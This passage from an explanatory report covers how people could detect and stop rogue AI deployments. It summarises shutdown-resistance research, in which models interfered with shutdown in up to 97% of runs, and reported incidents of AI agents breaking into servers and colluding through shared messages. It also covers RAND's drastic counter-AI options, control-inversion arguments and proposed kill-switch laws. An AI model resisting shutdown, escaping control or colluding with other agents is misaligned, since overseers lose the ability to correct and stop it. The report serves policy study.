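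This is the best evidence that people could have stopped a rogue deployment in early 2026. But an active investigation helps only after somebody becomes suspicious, and in July OpenAI's staff took nine days to link their agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. METR also expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months, so its conclusion may already be out of date.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report on the risks from its own models raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The post adds that Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess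 was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

In the section headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe hidden misalignment in all situations. If one did, the company claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. An argument that depends on models being too weak to do great harm becomes less convincing with each new model, unless the safeguards improve as quickly.

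In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR depends on the companies' cooperation. In the first exercise, any company could have left without the public knowing, and METR left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solid enough nor important enough to its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying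 it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most want to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to take control, so an outside checker has no agreed standard to apply.

### Switching the system off

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, tested whether models resist being switched off. The researchers gave models simple problems to solve and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish, even when instructed not to. In the worst case, a model did so in 97% of runs.

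Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the model was confused by instructions to both finish its work and accept shutdown. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in their tests. That makes self-preservation a less likely explanation, but a company's instructions will often conflict too, because the same agent has to finish the day's payments and stop when a director says so. It is safest to have a way of stopping the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation, such as a cloud account that only a person can use.

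Even a working off switch costs money to use. Suppose an alarm means there is a 5% chance that the trading company's agent is working against people, and stopping it for a week would cost $1 million. Stopping it is worthwhile if the harm it might do exceeds $20 million. But the company may be worth only $15 million, and its owners can't normally lose more than that. If the agent could do $1 billion of damage to other people, the expected harm would be $50 million, yet directors who considered only the owners would leave it running.

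This decision changes if the company keeps its old software working and a few trained staff on call, because a week without the agent might then cost $200,000. The directors should then stop the agent to prevent any harm above $4 million. In an ordinary year, a fallback looks like a waste of money, so companies under competitive pressure tend to cut it.

A shutdown costs far more when a developer switches off a model for all its customers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated the loss to the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. Shutting down an AI model that ran payments, deliveries and customer service for thousands of firms could cause a bigger disruption, so officials would hesitate to order it on weak evidence.

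### RAND's drastic options

If an AI system had already spread across the world and threatened humanity, governments might consider measures that would otherwise be absurd. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States could in principle carry out quickly and alone.

The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings weaken the pulse, and metal siding alone can cut its strength tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions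 for an attack and respond with their own nuclear weapons.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate. But the internet has no central switch, and its traffic can take many routes through more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown is impossible on any useful timescale. A partial one would hurt hospitals, banks and the people fighting the AI, and the copies would still be there when the connections came back.

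The last option is to release other AI programs, some to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs and others to find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this the most promising of the three options but also speculative. A program weak enough to control safely might lose to the rogue system, and a stronger one might get out of control itself. The defending programs would have a large advantage in computing power, because governments could give them whole data centres while the rogue system had to scavenge for machines.

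Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work against a system that had spread this far, and that prevention and planning with other countries matter more. Vermeer deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would do less damage if people knew where the copies were. The conclusion applies to the final stage of a takeover, so it has little bearing on the trading company's agent in its first month, when most of the agent's copies might be in two or three buildings.

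### Can people supervise a faster organisation?

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, thinks that all such defences would fail against a superintelligence. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes Aguirre's paper *Control Inversion* as a warning that increasingly capable AI will absorb power from people rather than grant it to them. The paper's website, *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, lists five abilities that people need for meaningful control: understanding the system, changing its goals, limiting its behaviour, overriding its decisions and shutting it down in an emergency.

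Aguirre argues that control is a contest, which people would lose to a superintelligence because it would be faster and better at strategy. Even a well-meaning superintelligence would be beyond human control, because it would think too fast and too deeply for people to follow. Competition also pushes companies and countries to hand over decisions before they have solved either problem.

If the trading company's agent works 50 times as fast as the directors, it does almost a year's work between weekly meetings. If it runs 1,000 copies, each writing 30 words a second without a break, together they write about 2.6 billion words a day. A person reading 200 words a minute for eight hours can read 96,000, so reading everything would take 27,000 people. The directors would have to rely on summaries written by the agent or another AI.

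People already supervise organisations whose work they can't read in full. The head of a large bank sees almost none of its emails and relies on accounts, audits, spending limits and employees reporting one another. Much of this could work for AI too, with some systems checking others as fast as they act. Defenders would also start with far more chips, many more copies of their AI systems, and control of the buildings and power lines, so they could cut off a machine's electricity without understanding it deeply.

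These replies are strongest against a system that is still small, and they are strong on only some of Aguirre's five requirements. Cutting the power gives people an emergency shutdown, but it doesn't let them understand or direct what the system does while it is on. A shutdown also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on the system. Greater numbers help the defenders only if their AI systems stay loyal. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack after reading one another's messages, which is a reason to use different models as guards and to test whether they will report each other.

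People disagree about whether defences could ever be good enough. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more hopeful RAND paper, which argues that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. If such defences were possible, they would be more valuable than an obedient AI, because they would also stop a person or government that used an obedient AI to seize power. Aguirre's argument doesn't rule this out for systems only somewhat better than people. For a system far better at nearly everything, it is hard to see what evidence could show beforehand whether the defences would hold.

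### Laws on reporting and shutdown

Two US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents to officials. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

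The July attack did not meet California's loss-of-control test because it injured nobody. Requiring injury leaves a serious gap in the company scenario, where a system might gather money and machines for months without hurting anyone. The length of the deadlines also matters, because copies that double every three days would grow 32-fold in 15 days but only double in 72 hours.

Neither state law lets officials order a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in July, would let federal officials do so. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from selling access to AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and report incidents within 15 days. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could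 order them to slow or shut down the model. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

The bill defines a serious incident much more broadly than California does. It includes any interference with a lawful shutdown, any hiding of actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, even if no one is hurt. But the bill excludes events during "structured testing", and the July attack grew out of a test. Lawyers could dispute whether an attack on another company's servers was still part of that test, although *AI models are escaping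 their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, uses the attack to argue for the bill.

Supporters quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argue that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a shutdown could harm businesses that depend on the model. The bill partly addresses this by having officials consider requiring a move to a backup system or an earlier version. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that a clever model might resist by copying itself, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, and that models have already tried all three. The fine may also be too small. A developer with $20 billion in yearly sales takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and keep most of its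 income, unless a court forced it to stop.

The trading company would not be covered, because it only uses AI. An order to its supplier would stop the agent's copies on the supplier's computers but not an open model the agent had installed elsewhere.

Other proposals are meant to keep dangerous systems from reaching customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under his proposal, governments could block risky training, and a company with a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The wait would give evaluators time to look for problems before they could spread to the next model, though the January break-in by a Claude model took more than 90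 days to find.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Others fear that Anthropic wants weak rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a draft Anthropic bill that leaked before Amodei published this plan. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the bill would override much of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record.

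The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, goes further than Amodei's plan. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Directors may leave a suspicious agent running because other people would bear most of the damage. Liability would address that problem at the developer, but it would not change the incentives of the trading company's directors.

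Experts have doubted that Congress will pass anything so broad. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, researchers questioned 24 American specialists in three rounds in early 2025. The specialists saw limited promise in most of the legal measures and became more sceptical with each round. The incidents of 2026 have since made lawmakers much more interested. But even if Congress passed the draft SAFE AI Act this month, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, in mid-2028. Kokotajlo's simplest estimate is that AI companies would by then rather lose their human programmers than their AI ones.
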